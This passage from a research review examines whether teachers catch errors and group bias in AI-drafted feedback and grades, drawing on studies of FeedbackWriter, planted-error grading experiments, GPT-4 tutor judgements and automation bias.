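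Lack of time would produce the same figure, since a teacher with 100 answers to get through may notice that a comment is wordy or slightly off and send it anyway. Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated suggestion too much, would also produce it. Borchers and colleagues warn against treating acceptance as agreement or trust.

An independent rating of the drafts that teachers left unchanged would be the most useful addition. Without one, the study cannot show how many of these drafts had faults or whether any were biased.

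### Empty comment boxes at the University of Michigan

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a large economics course that included an independent check of the AI's judgements. The researchers gave 11 teaching assistants a tool called FeedbackWriter. For each rubric criterion, GPT-4o highlighted the relevant sentences in a student's essay, judged whether the student had met the criterion and drafted a comment. The comment box stayed empty until the teaching assistant inserted that draft or a stock comment from earlier years, or wrote a new one.

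The assistants overturned 11.3% of the AI's judgements. An expert who separately judged 60 of the essays disagreed with GPT-4o on 15.4% of criteria. If GPT-4o was wrong that often throughout the course, the assistants left at least a quarter of its errors uncorrected, even if every change they made was right. This estimate is rough because it relies on one expert and some criteria leave room for disagreement. But the assistants were unusually well prepared, as all of them had earned an A or A+ in the course and taken a semester of training in giving feedback.

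The empty boxes may have made the assistants more selective. FeedbackWriter drafted a comment for every criterion, but the assistants inserted only about one in eight. Many of the unused drafts would have been praise for criteria that the student had met. The assistants edited only about 18% of the AI and stock comments they inserted, close to the 22% in Tutoria.

Students who received this feedback wrote better revisions than students whose assistants had no AI suggestions (d = 0.50). They did no better on a later test, and the suggestions saved the assistants no time. GPT-4o scored the revisions with the same procedure it had used to produce the suggestions, which may have favoured the students who received them. The trial had no group that received unreviewed AI feedback, so it does not show how much the assistants' review contributed.

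### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers who plant errors know exactly how many there are to find. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist stated which of the student's five answers were right, so the fair mark was easy to work out. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, which made the suggestion too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had suggested the mark and the rest that an AI system had.

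With the harsh suggestion, teachers' own marks missed the fair mark by an average of 1.38 points when the suggestion was attributed to a colleague and 1.58 points when it was attributed to an AI. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the average error with a colleague's suggestion. With the lenient suggestion, the average error was 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 points for an AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

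Teachers deferred more to suggestions labelled as AI, but that difference was smaller than the error they left in place under either label. The suggested mark was three points off, and teachers' marks were still about half that far from the fair mark in the harsh case and further in the lenient one. However, no group marked the work without a suggestion, so the suggestion may not have caused all of the remaining error. Some teachers may have given partial credit or disliked giving anyone a 2, whatever mark they had seen first.

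Some of the Michigan assistants said they preferred a strict AI to a generous one because its mistakes were easier to check. The Greek results are a reason to doubt this, since it was the harsh marks that teachers corrected less when they thought an AI had given them.

Goulas and colleagues attribute the deference mainly to a belief in the AI's ability. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI grader less able than the human one in both cases. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* emphasises that younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. Goulas and colleagues advise caution, because the intervals for some groups overlapped.

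Asking the AI to explain its answers does not reliably help reviewers find its errors. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, for example because it recognised effort rather than ability. GPT-4 gave a verdict on each item, and the researchers chose the items so that four of every 20 verdicts were wrong.

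| What the tutors saw | Tutors' errors where the AI was right | Tutors' errors where the AI was wrong | Tutors' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI verdict | 25% | 52% | 69.6% |
| AI verdict | 21% | 66% | 70.3% |
| AI verdict with written reasons | 16% | 75% | 72.6% |

The items that the AI got wrong were also hard for the tutors, and seeing a wrong verdict made them harder. When the AI gave written reasons, the tutors were more likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. Because it was usually right, this slightly raised their overall accuracy, but they still scored below the 80% they would have reached by accepting every verdict. Accepting every verdict, however, would have caught none of the AI's errors.

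Forty-eight people without the tutors' training followed the AI more closely than the tutors did. They were right more often overall, but wrong more often when the AI was wrong. Experience also protected radiologists only partly against AI errors in a study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. When an AI suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

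An AI's assessment can also change how a teacher judges the work itself. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, gave 214 university teachers the same paper with a made-up report from an AI detector. Teachers told that 87% of the paper was AI-written rated its originality, language and logical structure lower than teachers told that 7% was. If a harsh AI comment has a similar effect, a teacher who reads it before the essay may find faults she would otherwise not have noticed. Reading the essay first might prevent this, and the Michigan assistants said they made their own judgements before looking at the AI's.

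### Why reviewers miss patterns across groups

A reviewer can find a wrong mark by checking one piece of work, but may miss a bias across groups that way. Tan and colleagues found that models gave English learners more language corrections and fewer comments on their arguments. Each correction may fix a real mistake, so a teacher who reads only one may not notice the pattern.

Suppose 40% of a tool's comments to English learners don't address the argument, compared with 25% of its comments to other students. If each student in a class of 30 gets one comment and ten are English learners, a teacher who kept a tally would expect four such comments among the English learners and five among the other 20. Chance alone often produces a difference that large. The teacher would need about 150 comments for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual significance level.

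Even then, the teacher could not be sure that the tool was biased, because the two groups had written different essays. Unlike Tan and colleagues, she could not compare comments on the same essay under different labels, and she might not know which labels the tool received from the school's records.

Ordinary editing would remove little of such a gap. If teachers replaced a random 22% of comments with unbiased ones, 78% of the gap would still reach students. Teachers would remove more of the gap if they tended to change the biased comments, but they could widen it if they shared the bias.

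The planted errors in these experiments did not depend on who the student was. *Teacher Biases and AI*, a registered experiment, comes closer to testing for bias. Each teacher marks one handwritten script under a randomly chosen student name, and some have an AI assistant that is either consistently fair or consistently harsh. This design could show whether teachers resist harsh advice less for some names than for others, but the assistant is not designed to be harsher to one group. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, another registered experiment, varies the accuracy of the suggested grades and tests whether a short rationale helps teachers reject the wrong ones. To test whether teacher review protects against group bias, researchers would need to plant a difference between groups in the AI feedback and give each teacher a whole class's drafts to review.
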